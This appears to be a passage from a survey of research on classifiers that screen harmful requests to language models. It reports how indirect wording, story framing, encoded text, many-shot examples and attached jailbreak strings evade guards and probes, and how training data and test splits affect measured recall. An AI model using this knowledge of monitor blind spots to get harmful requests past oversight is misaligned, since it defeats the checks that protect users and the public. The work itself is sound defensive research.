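Karne's 647 requests came from three public test sets, and Claude Opus 5, a language model, rewrote them at three levels of bluntness. The blunt version names the harmful aim outright, the direct version states it in neutral words, and the indirect version implies it, sometimes through a fictional or hypothetical pretext. The original wording is kept for the level it already fits. Two judge models had to agree that each rewrite asked for the same thing in the same detail, and that each level was at least two points out of ten more explicit than the level below it.

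Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67 because the rewriting failed, including 29 that the rewriter refused, most of them about biology. As with other generators that refuse, some of the most serious requests are missing. Two people checked 100 of the remaining sets and found the request unchanged in 97% and 100% of them. They usually agreed on which version was indirect, but they reproduced the full order of the three versions only about a third of the time, mostly because they confused direct with blunt. The most reliable comparisons are therefore between indirect wording and the other two levels.

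Karne then sent every version to Google's Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted it as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

An indirect request might ask for something milder, in which case the model would be right to answer it. To test this, Karne graded each answer as a reply to the original request. The model refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

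### Recall on answered requests

A monitor adds little by flagging a request that the protected model would refuse anyway. Karne therefore measured recall separately on the requests the model answered and those it refused:

$$\text{recall}_{\text{answered}}(\tau) = P(s(x) \ge \tau \mid x \text{ harmful and answered}).$$

The test covered four guards, two probes and Latent Guard, which compares the protected model's internal state with its average state on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The linear probe uses only the last token of the request, while the attention probe learns which tokens to weight. All seven monitors were set to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts. The recall figures below are for the indirect versions. The last column counts how many of the 344 requests had a version that the monitor missed and the model answered.

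| Monitor | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

Every monitor does worse on answered requests, which matter more, than on refused ones. The guard gpt-oss-safeguard has the smallest gap here, but on the direct versions it still caught 78% of refused requests and only 39% of answered ones. Loosening the thresholds until the monitors flagged 10% of ordinary prompts narrowed the gap but did not close it.

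The overlap makes the combined system weaker than the separate figures suggest. The linear probe missed 57% of the indirect requests, and the model answered 53% of them. If these outcomes were unrelated, about 30% of the requests would have passed the probe and received an answer, but about 42% did.

Answered requests differ from refused ones in more than wording, and may be milder. Karne checked this by splitting the results into eight harm categories. In all eight, the four guards' average recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones. Differences in severity within a category could still explain part of the gap. But they cannot explain why, when only the wording of a request changed, the guards flagged it less often and the model answered it more often.

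Combining two of these monitors helped little. The best pair, which flagged a prompt if either monitor did, missed 108 of the 344 requests and flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. At that same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne limited each pair to flagging 1% of ordinary prompts in total, no pair using this rule beat the best single monitor, and averaging the two monitors' rankings beat it for only one of 21 pairs. Pairing a probe with a guard did help Cunningham and colleagues, but they had trained both for the same narrow policy.

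### Bluntness as a shortcut

The guards might miss indirect requests because indirect wording contains less evidence of harm, or because they treat bluntness itself as evidence. Karne tested the second possibility by editing Qwen3Guard's activations. The experiment used half of the requests to compute the average difference between the guard's activations on the blunt and indirect versions. It then added that difference to the activations for answered indirect requests in the other half, leaving their text unchanged.

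Before the edit, the guard flagged 26% of these requests. Adding half of the average difference raised this to 91%, and adding the full difference raised it to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

Computing the difference from harmless prompts, rewritten at the same three levels, worked nearly as well, and a full step raised the flagged share to 96%. This is good evidence that Qwen3Guard uses bluntness as a shortcut. However, the test covered only one guard and one kind of edit, and an average difference in activations may include other features that accompany blunt wording.

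The protected model showed a similar pattern. Its internal measure of a request's harmfulness fell as the wording softened and was lowest for the requests the model answered. Latent Guard applies a threshold to this measure, so it misses the same requests.

### What different training sets teach

A natural remedy for a guard that relies on bluntness is to train it on harmful requests at every level of bluntness. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and kept all versions of the other 197 for testing. The model answered the indirect versions of 105 of those 197. Each guard's threshold again flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, and the results are averages of three training runs.

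The table below includes two further checks on harmless text. One uses ordinary prompts worded indirectly. The other uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain a harmful-sounding word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. The last column is average recall on 24 outside test sets.

| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall, outside sets |
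|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful rewrites, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless rewrites | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |

Training on harmful rewrites alone gave the highest recall, but also produced the false alarms on indirect wording described earlier. Adding harmless rewrites removed nearly all of these false alarms and kept most of the gain in recall.

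Karne also tried adding 1,350 hard negatives from the OR-Bench benchmark. Hard negatives are the usual remedy for false alarms, but these barely reduced them on XSTest and erased the whole improvement on the outside sets. Recall on requests that use persuasion, such as an appeal to an expert's authority, fell from 36% to 4%. Like those requests, OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect, but they are labeled harmless.

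This damage does not appear in the first column, where recall on the held-out rewrites rose slightly, from 89% to 91%, when Karne added OR-Bench. The same language model wrote both the training and test rewrites, so the guard could probably recognise that model's style of indirectness while learning to ignore other styles. A developer who tested only on held-out rewrites would have kept the hard negatives.

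### Every style under both labels

A simple ratio helps explain these results. How strongly a style counts as evidence of harm in the training data depends on

$$\frac{P(\text{style} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{style} \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

The style alone doesn't help predict the label when the ratio is 1, but the guard can reduce its training loss by relying on the style when the ratio is far from 1.

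Only 14 of the 647 original requests, about 2%, were indirect. In the third row of the table, OR-Bench makes up half of the harmless data, so if all its prompts count as indirect, indirect wording is about 23 times as common there as in the harmful data. A guard trained on this mixture can do well by treating indirect wording as a sign of safety. This guard caught 4% of the answered indirect requests.

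Harmful rewrites have the opposite effect because they make a third of the harmful data indirect. If 2% of ordinary prompts are also indirect, the style is about 17 times as common among harmful examples. If harmless rewrites are added as well, a third of each set is indirect and the style is equally common in both. Adding OR-Bench to those rewrites makes about two thirds of the harmless data indirect, so the style is again more common among harmless examples, by two to one.

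Karne concludes that every style should appear in both harmful and harmless examples. This rule applies to vocabulary as much as to directness. Even the guard trained on unmodified requests flagged 13.7% of XSTest, because words such as "kill" appeared in its harmful examples but rarely in its harmless ones.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same rule to vocabulary. Its training pairs keep the topic and wording and change only the intent, so the same sensitive words appear under both labels for every harm on its list. But matching vocabulary does not remove other differences in style. Karne's harmless rewrites matched directness, and the false positive rate on XSTest was still 9.4%.

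To reduce this, Karne added 450 harmless requests that contain harmful-sounding words, each written at the three levels, and changed the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + w\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ harmless}]\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term trains the guard to predict the right label. The second, called a distillation term, penalises the new guard $p_\theta$ when its verdicts on harmless text differ from those of the original guard $p_{\text{old}}$. The weight $w$ was 1. Together, these changes cut the XSTest rate to 4.8% and kept recall on answered indirect requests at 88%, but recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%.

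The source of the harmless text also matters. When Karne trained on harmless requests with harmful-sounding words and left out ordinary ones, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts a score near 1. The threshold therefore had to rise to 0.9995, and recall on answered indirect requests dropped to 40%. In an earlier attempt, the harmless training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used to set the threshold. The thresholds rose above 0.99, and the guard trained on unmodified requests did worse than one with no extra training.

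### How much the rewrites gain

After training on both kinds of rewrite, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the answered indirect requests among the held-out rewrites while flagging 1% of ordinary prompts. The original model caught only 68%, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary prompts.

The improvement is much smaller on outside sets than on the held-out data. The retrained guard's average recall on the outside sets was 55% at a 1% false positive rate on ordinary prompts, and the original guard's was close to that, at 53%, when its false positive rate was 2%. Retraining therefore raised recall on these sets about as much as doubling the false positive rate would have. That is useful in production, where false alarms are the limiting factor.

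Most of this gain came from persuasively worded requests, where recall rose from 8% to 36%. Recall on adversarial prompts and harmful requests from real chats rose only from 68.2% to 69.3%. The 24 test sets also cover a narrower range of requests than their number suggests, because 21 of them are different rewordings of requests from one benchmark, SORRY-Bench. These tests measure recall on new wording and framing but don't directly measure it on new kinds of harm.

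Karne repeated the main experiments with Llama Guard 3 and found the same pattern, but stronger. Training on harmful rewrites raised recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of harmless indirect prompts. Harmless rewrites cut this to 1.3% and lowered recall to about 90%. Fine-tuning worsened performance more on XSTest, where the false positive rate was 30%, or 13% with the distillation term.

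Labels also remain a problem, because the judges who confirmed each rewrite's intent saw the original request beside it, whereas a guard gets only the rewrite. A clinic letter explaining an absence, for example, could be a forgery or a routine document. If rewriting removes enough of the evidence, no training set will enable a guard to tell the two apart from the text alone. The low false positive rate on harmless rewrites is only partly reassuring, because those rewrites came from ordinary prompts, most of which probably had little to do with forgery or any other harm.

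### Training for agreement between paraphrases

A guard can also learn from paraphrases without labels. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guards to give all paraphrases of a text the same score. Their guards judge a model's responses, so the paraphrases are of responses and not of users' requests. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, writes several versions of each response and discards those whose meaning it judges to have changed. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the guard's scores for the remaining versions, the training loss is

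$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|,$$

where $\hat p$ is a single target for the whole set. Here a score is the probability that a response is safe, so higher means safer.

The choice of target matters because a guard that gives every text the same score has a loss of zero. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean of the scores as the target, the guards drifted towards rating everything safe. Their labels became very consistent but less accurate. Using the median also reduced accuracy.

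The preferred method sets a target score based on how the scores are spread. Suppose the five versions of a response score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The mean is 0.39 and the median is 0.20. Because a few high scores stretch the distribution upwards, the method sets the target at the 25th percentile, 0.15, which is among the scores of the less safe versions. If a few low scores stretch the distribution downwards, the target is the 75th percentile, and if the spread is roughly even, it is the 40th.

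Pinneri and Louizos tested six guards from three families. They counted a response as flipped if at least one paraphrase moved its score across 0.5. Before training, fewer than 1% of the responses a guard confidently rated safe flipped, compared with 36% to 75% of those it confidently rated unsafe. Rewording therefore mostly changed unsafe ratings to safe ones. Training cut the average flip rate by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard, and changed accuracy on a separate benchmark by −0.1 to +3.3 percentage points.

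A guard can become much more consistent with little gain in accuracy. The smaller ShieldGemma had the largest relative fall in flips, from 35% to 6.5%, but its accuracy rose from 48% to 49%. The conservative targets also push scores towards unsafe, so with a fixed threshold of 0.5, a guard that flagged too little could gain accuracy just by flagging more.

The method can also reinforce a guard's mistakes. Suppose a guard scores five phrasings of a harmful response at 0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, where higher means safer. Because only a few scores are low, the method sets the target at 0.85, and training pushes the one phrasing the guard clearly rated harmful, at 0.10, towards a safe rating. Labelled rewrites avoid this because the target comes from the label rather than the guard's current scores.

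Some of the flips may not have been mistakes. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs that the paraphrase-filtering model labeled as equivalent had the same meaning. Requiring high confidence raised this to 92% but kept only 6.5% of the true matches. One pair that passed as equivalent consists of a neutral sentence about people returning to their national jurisdictions and a familiar xenophobic phrase, and a guard may be right to score those two differently.

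Results on unfamiliar styles were mixed. Pinneri and Louizos rewrote responses as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Verdict flips fell for all six guards among responses confidently rated unsafe, but rose for three guards among responses confidently rated safe. The larger Granite Guardian's flip rate on the safe-rated responses rose from 19% to 27%.

### A thousand variants of one attack

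In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) developed proliferation as an emergency response to newly discovered jailbreaks. They assumed that a developer will not prevent every jailbreak but may notice a few successful ones. A language model reads one observed attack, summarises its strategy and applies it to a different harmful request. The developer then trains the monitor on the resulting attacks.

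They used six known strategies and made 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each. The first part of the tests used the same strategies on new requests, and the second used altered versions of the strategies.

| Strategy seen in training | Altered version in the test |
|---|---|
| An attacking model refines a request until it works | The same, with some words misspelled or translated |
| A table or program to complete hides the request | A paragraph to complete hides it |
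| The user asks for a warning in place of a refusal | The same, with an added instruction about how to begin |
| Many examples of compliance come before the request | More examples |
| A conversation approaches the request gradually | The same, with the user's messages encoded |
| The request is in one of two simple codes | Morse code |

The six altered versions stay close to the originals. One only adds more examples, and none introduces an unrelated strategy. The requests in training and in both tests all come from one benchmark of harmful instructions. The experiment therefore tests small changes in framing on new requests of familiar kinds.

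The best of five defences was fine-tuning the guard model Llama Guard 2. Peng and colleagues trained it on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, then reset its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. After one observed example of each strategy, attack success fell more than 240-fold on the strategies seen in training and more than 15-fold on the altered versions, averaged over three protected models.

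Repeated templates probably account for much of the 240-fold figure. Another defence was a list of text patterns that blocked any prompt containing certain sequences of characters. After one example per strategy, this list alone cut success on the seen strategies more than 15-fold. Fixed patterns can work that well only if many of the test attacks share wording with the training ones. On the altered versions, the list's performance deteriorated much more than the guard's.

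Peng and colleagues also compared different numbers of generated variants. The fine-tuned guard allowed 12% of attacks across the two tests combined when trained with no variants, and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. When they had fewer variants, they repeated existing examples to keep the amount of training the same, so the gain came from having different examples rather than from extra training steps.

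The generator's capability mattered less than the number of variants. Among models of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, moving from the weakest to the strongest cut the rate of attack success against the guard by about 40%, though not steadily. The other defences hardly benefited from a stronger generator, whereas adding variants roughly halved attack success against the list of text patterns and a classifier based on embeddings. A developer with a fixed budget would probably do better to generate more variants with an adequate model than fewer with the best one.

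An adequate model still makes mistakes. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the generator was supposed to write a request for a dangerous device but instead wrote one for a device that would warn a community of an emergency. The text kept the framing but was no longer harmful, and labelling such a text as harmful teaches the guard to flag the framing by itself.

The training data make this more likely even when every variant is correct. The examples that use the six strategies are labelled harmful, while the harmless examples are ordinary prompts. By Karne's rule, the guard could learn that an encoded message or an unfinished program is harmful whatever it contains. Refusals of WildChat prompts rose only slightly, but few of those prompts are likely to use such framings, so this check would barely detect the problem. The fine-tuned guard had also trained on WildChat prompts, which Peng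 and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain its low refusal rate there. Applying the same strategies to harmless requests, as Qi and colleagues did with their disguises, would address the risk more directly.

### Attacks that came later

Attackers' later prompts are a better test of a classifier than known strategies altered by hand. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes such a test, using about 16,000 prompts from the bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues ran. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

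These were real attempts by people adapting to a defence. But the later attacks came from the same programme, and some participants probably continued with strategies that already appeared in the earlier half. The classifier's false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. As a remedy, Anthropic suggests generating more harmless advanced biology text, which would again put the same style under both the harmful and harmless labels.

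The process is fast enough to be practical. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, though putting it into production could add days. A quick response can start only after somebody notices the attack, so Anthropic also pays for reports of jailbreaks, monitors external forums and runs slower classifiers on past traffic. Peng and colleagues add that a quick response suits misuse that requires many exchanges, but protects much less when a single answer can do serious damage.

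Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly jailbreaks change. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the share missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

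Letting an existing monitor label new examples worked here, despite the argument against it, because most of these jailbreaks changed gradually. If the detector catches nearly all of this week's attacks, its labels are accurate enough to train it for next week's slightly different ones. Piet and colleagues say their method fails on completely new attacks.

The data may also make change look slower than it was. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for their favourites. Piet and colleagues sampled each day's attacks in proportion to the votes, so old jailbreaks with many votes could keep reappearing. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

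Another way to find new attacks is to flag whatever looks unfamiliar. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, built a small guard that measures how far a prompt lies from its training data,

$$d(x) = \min_{c}\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the guard's internal representation of the prompt, $\mu_c$ is the average representation of safe or unsafe training prompts, and $\Sigma$ is their shared covariance, which adjusts for directions in which prompts vary more. A prompt beyond a set distance triggers an update to the guard. In tests on jailbreaks, this check found 95.5% of unfamiliar attacks, and the guard reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of two updates.

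The updates were quick, but an unusual harmless prompt would also trigger one, which is a common weakness of novelty detection. Yang and colleagues also used jailbreak prompts as examples of unfamiliar input during training, so the guard was trained on some examples of what it had to detect. Their test attacks include encoded text and requests wrapped in program code, which are easy to tell apart from ordinary English. The check might not flag an indirectly worded request in plain English as unfamiliar.

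Piet and colleagues developed a more specific check that works much like proliferation. It separates a suspicious prompt into the possible jailbreak and the request it carries, attaches the possible jailbreak to several known harmful questions, and sends them to a model. If the model now answers those questions, the prompt probably contains a working jailbreak, whether or not it resembles an earlier one. At a false positive rate of 1%, this check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the weekly retrained detector, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed. Because the check only detects jailbreaks, it would not recognise a new kind of harmful request that a model answers without one.

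## Tests on kinds of misuse left out of training

To find out whether a monitor catches unfamiliar misuse, researchers leave some examples of misuse out of training and test the monitor on them later. The result means different things depending on which examples they leave out. For example, from a collection of requests to forge documents, they could leave out a random fifth, every request that uses a fictional story, or every request about medical documents.

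| Test design | What is new in the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual examples | Near-copies can land on both sides |
| Held-out dataset | A source, with its own wording, format and topics | Several things change at once |
| Held-out attack family | Framing | The underlying requests may be familiar |
| Held-out harm category | Kind of harm | Wording and framing often stay the same |
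| Split by date | Whatever appeared later | Old attacks keep recurring |
| Private, newly written prompts | Whatever the writers thought of | Sets are small and reflect the writers' ideas |
| Open human red teaming | Attacks aimed at this particular monitor | Results depend on the attackers' time, pay and access |

Researchers can combine these designs. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) splits 808 harmful requests in half and applies 12 jailbreaks to each half. Training uses one half with five jailbreaks that wrap the request in fixed text. The test uses the other half and includes seven jailbreaks left out of training, one that wraps the request and six that rewrite it. Success on those seven can't come from memorising the requests or the attacks. The paper tests a defence that changes the model's behaviour, but the same design would work for a monitor.

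### How a test leaks into training

A random split is the easiest test to run and to pass. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much easier it is to pass. He collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on the activations of four models. He tested each probe first with random splits and then by leaving out one dataset at a time.

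| Model | AUROC, random splits | AUROC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, a harmless prompt scored higher than a malicious one 0.4% of the time with random splits and 8.8% of the time on unseen datasets.

Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well on a random split by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset from the same Llama activations 89% of the time. But accuracy was also lower on datasets with both kinds of prompt when they were left out of training. On one with equal numbers of each, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not.

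Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. None of the seven standard remedies he tried improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

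The Llama probe also made errors on unfamiliar harmless text. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.4% of one unseen set of ordinary instructions and 17.4% of an unseen set of company emails.

Shared templates are another source of leakage. Of the 3,900 jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected, 3,000 come from 76 templates, or about 39 per template. Nearly every jailbreak contains a different harmful request, which stops a detector from memorising the requests, but a random split would still put almost every template in both the training and test sets.

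Splitting by date reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people keep reusing popular templates. The detector trained on the first month missed 5.5% of jailbreaks nine months later, but that figure averages over old and new templates. If 80% of the later jailbreaks used old templates and the detector still missed only 0.2% of those, it would have missed about 27% of the jailbreaks that used new templates.

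In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that the 500 prompts in one public attack set all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the string attached to it. They built a version with 850 different requests. One detector's recall was nearly the same on both, at 11.4% on the original set and 11.2% on the new one, but testing on the original set alone could not show whether recall would change with different requests.

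Synthetic data have a similar structure. For their training data, Martin and Roger had a language model write 15 conversations for each combination of a user persona and a scenario. With ten personas, up to 150 conversations share a scenario, so a random split would test a monitor on scenarios from its training data. Their main tests avoid this by using different datasets. A developer with only one synthetic dataset can at least keep each scenario, template and underlying request on one side of the split. The generator's style would still appear on both sides, as in Karne's test on held-out rewrites.

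### Twelve unseen attack families

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a protected model's activations or gradients, on four models and 12 families of jailbreaks. One was a linear probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of which used the test attacks. On Llama 3, its average AUROC across the families was 0.938. Its average recall was 68.3% with the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate and 41.6% for a 1% rate. No other combination of detector and model had higher average recall at the 1% setting.

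Despite these averages, the same probe caught none of the attacks in the family with attached strings, at either threshold. Another detector, MTK, compares a prompt with 1,600 stored examples. It caught 96.9% of 850 requests without the strings but only 0.7% of the same requests with them, so the strings must account for the difference.

Recall on a single family can also change abruptly with the threshold. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the original attached-string attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Attacks built in the same way tend to get similar scores, so they cross the threshold together. Testing at only one threshold could make the detector look either very weak or perfect on that family.

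The harmless prompts used to set the threshold matter just as much. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on a curated set of instructions, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2 but also flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. Resetting it on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate close to the intended 5% but cut the average share of attacks caught to 57.0%.

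They also tested adding examples of an attack that the detector misses. They replaced 200 of MTK's stored harmful examples with attached-string attacks and reset the threshold. On Llama 3, recall on attached-string attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall on attached-string attacks fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average recall on the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. When they swapped in ordinary harmful prompts instead, Mistral's average recall on the other families fell only to 41.7%.

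A guard with many more parameters might lose less performance on other inputs when trained on new examples. But a developer who adds synthetic examples of one attack and tests only on that attack would miss this loss.

### Unseen categories

Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of training. When he removed both datasets of plain harmful requests, accuracy on them fell to 44.6%, compared with 71.1% when he removed one at a time. Removing both jailbreak datasets lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.8% to 69.8%.

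These categories are forms of attack, not kinds of harm, so the first result shows that a probe must be trained on some plain harmful requests. Results varied widely even within that category. With only the tested dataset left out of training, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* tests its guard on unseen kinds of harm, and the guard did well on three of four topics. But all four topics came from one dataset, WildGuardMix, and the guard had trained on requests from that dataset about other topics. A guard may do well on a new kind of harm when the requests resemble those it trained on. Neither experiment cleanly tests a new kind of harm in an unfamiliar style, which may be how it first appears in real traffic.

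### From cyber harm to another monitoring task

Martin and Roger tested a larger difference between training and test data. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer a written classification question with a single token. One training set had 50,000 synthetic conversations, each labeled for whether the user wanted help causing cyber harm. In the test, the models read records of AI agents at work and had to classify whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody requested.

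They compared the gain from cyber training with the gain from training on the test task itself:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{cyber}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{untrained}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{in-domain}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

Cyber training produced 75% of the AUROC gain that in-domain training did. For example, if in-domain training raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92, cyber training would raise it to 0.89. Even the in-domain model was not trained on the agents' test environments, so familiarity with them doesn't inflate the comparison.

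Training on chemical harm or on the sentiment of film reviews transferred less well, so similarity to the new task evidently matters. However, the model trained on film reviews did surprisingly well on a second test, finding hidden reasoning about an unrelated problem. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that test. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from learning to give sensible scores, whatever the subject.

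Data from a neighbouring domain also helped when some in-domain data were available. Performance was still improving when the training mix had 14 times as much cyber data as in-domain data. A developer with a few hundred real examples of a new harm could therefore benefit from adding thousands of examples of a related one.

However, the classification question describes the new task in detail, including warning signs, so the model is applying an unfamiliar definition rather than detecting a harm that nobody has defined. The result is most relevant to a developer who has just written a new policy and has little data for it.

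Training on a single task also caused two kinds of failure, which Martin and Roger call overflowing and sticking. In overflowing, a model trained to identify cyber harm began flagging chemical harm and misinformation, although it was asked only about cyber attacks. In sticking, the model kept answering its old question when given a new one. When asked whether the user was French, it answered yes for conversations about cyber harm, which it had not done before training.

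Overflowing, in which a monitor flags harms other than those it was trained to catch, complicates tests on held-out harms. It would count as successful generalisation in a monitor meant to catch every kind of misuse, but would produce false alarms in Anthropic's chemical-weapons guard, which treats other harms as harmless. A developer can't tell which is happening from a test that measures only recall.

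Training on general instructions after the classification training largely fixed both failures but slightly reduced performance on the original task. The order mattered because each classification example provides only one token to learn from. When Martin and Roger mixed the two kinds of data, the much longer instruction examples outweighed the classification ones.

### What makes an input hard for a probe

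Kramár and colleagues deliberately left some kinds of input out of training when they built probes to detect cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the share of attacks that three probes and a prompted language model missed. Kramár and colleagues selected the windowed probe for further experiments.

| Monitor | Short attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Long inputs | Known jailbreaks | Requests hidden in stories |
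|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The probes were trained on short and multi-turn attacks but not on jailbreaks or stories, and only one was trained on long inputs. Yet the windowed probe missed 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks and 2.4% of the jailbreaks. Whether a kind of attack was included in training evidently doesn't determine how hard it is to detect. A good result on a kind left out of training is therefore more convincing if other monitors miss many attacks of that kind.

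The ordinary attention probe had difficulty with long inputs because it takes a weighted average over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage can have little effect on the score. With equal weights, ten tokens that score 5 among 990 that score −1 give an average of −0.94. The windowed probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, which here is 5.

Taking the maximum score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless document offers many chances for a high score. Two probes that used the single highest-scoring token caught every attack in long inputs but flagged 44% and 82% of the harmless ones. The windowed probe flagged only 1.2% and needed no long training examples. For inputs longer than those in training, its design worked nearly as well as adding long examples, which made the process 22 times as expensive.

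Every monitor in the table missed a larger share of the requests hidden in stories than of the short attacks, multi-turn attacks or known jailbreaks. A language model hid each request in a story, and an automatic grader confirmed that the protected model's answer was harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the fewest of these requests, but it also flagged 14% of short harmless cybersecurity requests, twice the windowed probe's rate.

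Testing on familiar data also made it harder to choose a good probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Another version often did much better on the test data, which came from different distributions. Choosing that version by its test results would have been leakage, because the test data would have influenced the choice of monitor.

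### The public–private gap

Private prompts avoid one form of leakage, because no developer can have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* found that Qwen3Guard-8B did far worse on 145 private prompts than on 1,300 public ones. The paper reports lower accuracy on the private prompts for all the guards it compares, but those figures are misleading because about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the private ones.

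A guard that passes nearly everything gets most harmless prompts right, so it will seem to do better on the public set. The paper's other figures are enough to calculate recall on each set to within a few points. The ranges below reflect uncertainty about how many of the ten harmless private prompts each guard passed.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, private | Implied recall, public | Implied recall, private |
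|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
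| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's recall fell almost as much as its accuracy, so it did get worse at catching harmful prompts. The larger Llama Guard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. The smaller Granite Guardian had the smallest gap in accuracy, and the paper calls it the best at generalising, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and handled just 65.7% of harmless ones correctly. It also sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict.

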